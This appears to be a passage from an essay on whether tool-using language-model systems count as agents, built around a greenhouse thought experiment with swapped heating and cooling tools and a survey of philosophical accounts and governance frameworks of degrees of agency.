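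The model may keep calling `heat` until the plants freeze. A thermostat connected to the wrong device would do the same, and Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. Or the model may try `cool`, get a reading of 16°C, and keep calling `cool` until the greenhouse reaches 20°C. It might also stop and tell the user that the tools seem to be reversed, as a careful gardener might.

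Success here could still come from a simple rule, such as "if the reading moves the wrong way, try the other tool". To check, the user can next ask for 12°C. A system that has learned about the swap calls `heat` at once, while one that follows the rule calls `cool` and changes tools only after the temperature rises. The user can also say that the temperature no longer matters. An agent that compensated for the swap only to control the temperature should then stop doing so. Kenton and colleagues use the same test to work out what a system's goal is. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice.

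An engineer could write a short program that remembers whether the wires are crossed and passes all of these checks. Kenton and colleagues aim for a weak notion of agency, which simple systems can meet. Anyone who thinks the program obviously isn't an agent has a reason to require more than the causal test.

*AutoEnv* (2025) describes a related experiment that reversed labels instead of tools. In one small game, the display showed high numbers where the true values were low. Agents given a hint that meanings might be inverted could often say that the labels were flipped, but they had trouble turning this into a strategy that worked consistently. When they had to infer the reversal from rare rewards or messages that an action was incorrect, they largely failed. The models tested are more than a year old, and the greenhouse test is easier because the first call already shows that something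 is wrong, so strong models today would probably pass it. In a harder version, both tools would return only "done", and the agent would have to think of checking a thermometer. The results on quiet failures suggest that many agents would then miss the swap.

To test for agency, the agent has to learn that a tool has changed from the tool's effects. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) proposes a useful but different test, in which the environment announces that a tool is obsolete and names a replacement. An agent can pass by following that instruction, even if it is indifferent to what either tool does.

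### Adapting now and having been trained

When the agent in the greenhouse switches to `cool`, its weights stay the same. Only the text it reads has changed, which now includes a temperature that is too high. Training by outcomes changes the weights, usually before any customer uses the model. A system can have either kind of adaptation without the other, and the two accounts disagree about which one matters for agency.

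| System | Kenton and colleagues | Butlin |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by imitation, keeps calling `heat` | not an agent | not an agent |
| Learned by imitation, switches to `cool` | arguably an agent | not an agent, unless learning within a conversation counts |
| Learned from outcomes, keeps calling `heat` | an agent only together with its training process | an agent |
| Learned from outcomes, switches to `cool` | arguably an agent | an agent |

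The word "arguably" is needed because "policy" can be read in two ways. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained system with frozen weights generally isn't an agent by itself, because its policy no longer changes. A language model's policy could be the whole mapping from transcripts to next calls, which is also frozen and already includes the switch to `cool`. It could instead be how the system uses its two tools, which did change because of the tools' effects. The second reading seems closer to the case of the mouse, which learns about the ice from repeated trials, but the definition doesn't require it.

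### Whose action, and whose goal?

Agency could belong to the model and the harness together. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the agentic system as the language model plus the harness. A critic may object that the model in the greenhouse only writes text and the harness operates the heater, so only the harness acts. But a general acts by giving orders, even without firing a shot. The comparison holds only to the extent that the model determines what happens. If code in the harness notices the falling temperature and swaps the tools, the combined system will pass the test with almost any model inside it.

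Another objection is that the goal comes from the prompt. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports critics' view that language models have no goals independent of their prompts and only mimic agency. Employees also get many of their goals from others, and we don't deny that they act. But they have other goals, such as earning a living, that explain why they accept a task and might make them refuse it. This difference is decisive on Barandiaran's account but irrelevant to Kenton and colleagues' test, which depends on what the system pursues, not where the goal came from.

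van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, offer a position in between. They allow that every autonomous system starts with goals that someone or something else set, but they expect an agent to form new ones along the way. A capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open everything it finds. They also require that the agent's own history, its adaptable set of abilities and its surroundings shape what it does. They considered Coscientist, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to search the web, write code and run chemistry equipment. It didn't qualify, because its set of tools was fixed and it kept nothing from one experiment to the next.

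Developers have since removed some of these obstacles. Agents with a shell can write their own programs, and many can store notes for later sessions. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil expected this and suggested that a system with both features should count as a potential agent. It is less clear that current systems form goals the way the capuchin does. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean set themselves many new tasks, but each task served the goal they already had.

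A model that uses tools may only be playing a character. In a 2023 simulation of a small town by Park and colleagues, which van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss, a character named Isabella planned a Valentine's party and invited nine others, three of whom passed the invitation on. Park and colleagues compared their characters to figures in a Disney film and said that the characters didn't imply genuine agency. Tools weaken this comparison because they let a model have real effects, such as refunding a customer's money. In this respect, the model is more like an actor who signs a real cheque on stage. But we explain the actor's signature by the actor's own reasons for taking part, and it isn't clear that a model has any reasons behind the role. If a new system prompt replaces every goal that the system seemed to have, those goals belonged to the role. Goals that persisted under many different roles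 would be better evidence that the system has some of its own.

### Is there anything that persists?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents. An agent, they say, must be distinguishable from its surroundings and recognisable as the same thing later, and its descriptions and actions must not contradict one another. Four features of language models, they argue, make these conditions hard to meet: the model stores nothing between runs, its outputs are partly random, small changes in wording can alter them a great deal, and it receives everything as text. They think memory and tools reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the apparent continuity depends on whoever selects and edits the text the model receives.

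The lack of memory is weaker evidence against agency than it may seem. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to pursue his aims. He sometimes acts badly because people tamper with his notes, but he does act. Within a single task, the transcript serves as the model's notes.

Randomness and sensitivity to wording are matters of degree, and researchers have measured both. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half of ThinkingBox's tasks on every attempt, and the agents in the Princeton study kept at least three quarters of their accuracy when someone reworded the request. This behavior is much more stable than Perrier and Bennett's description suggests, though an employer would worry about a clerk whose accuracy fell by a quarter when customers phrased their requests differently.

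Copying is a harder problem, because a harness can continue the greenhouse transcript from just after the first bad reading in two separate runs, one of which switches tools while the other freezes the plants. Both have an equal claim to be the agent that received the request, so it is awkward to speak of one lasting agent with commitments to keep. Each can still pursue a goal until the run ends.

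### Degrees of agency in governance

People who regulate or audit these systems can't wait for philosophers to agree, and they have developed graded notions that avoid the question. Chan and colleagues, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), describe four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
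- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its designers made it for decisions that depend on one another over time, or for predictions about the distant future.

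They state that this isn't a definition of agency for humans or things in general. The words "as if" also let an auditor assess goal-directedness without deciding whether the goal is the system's own.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents by four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), the complexity of the system's goals and the generality of its abilities. A system can be high on one and low on another. A program that trades shares unattended has high autonomy and efficacy but little generality. A chatbot without tools is more general, since it can discuss almost anything, but it has low efficacy.

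Some of these properties depend more on how the model is deployed than on the model itself. If a company stops requiring an employee to approve each refund, the system's impact becomes more direct, though the model is the same. This change is irrelevant to agency on a philosophical account such as Davidson's or Butlin's, but it may be the most important change the company could make for a customer who might lose money.

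People also use "autonomy" in different senses. In governance, it usually means working without supervision. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites a stricter sense from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which a system is less autonomous the more it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. An agent that follows a detailed runbook overnight without supervision is highly autonomous in the first sense but much less so in the second.

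Researchers have begun to measure some of these degrees. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates goal-directedness from ability by examining how models combine skills toward a larger goal. For example, a model that measures blocks accurately when that is the whole task, but carelessly when it needs the heights to build a tower, isn't fully using its ability for the goal. Most of the models tested, which came from leading companies, fell short in this way.

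*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, uses Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to explain why agents bring new risks. A chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on what it wrote, but an agent with tools can break into a website directly. The survey also cites the philosopher Seth Lazar's concern that the companies running such agents could gain influence over their users and the businesses the agents deal with. That influence would grow with the number of purchases and bookings made through the agents, whether or not the agents had goals of their own.
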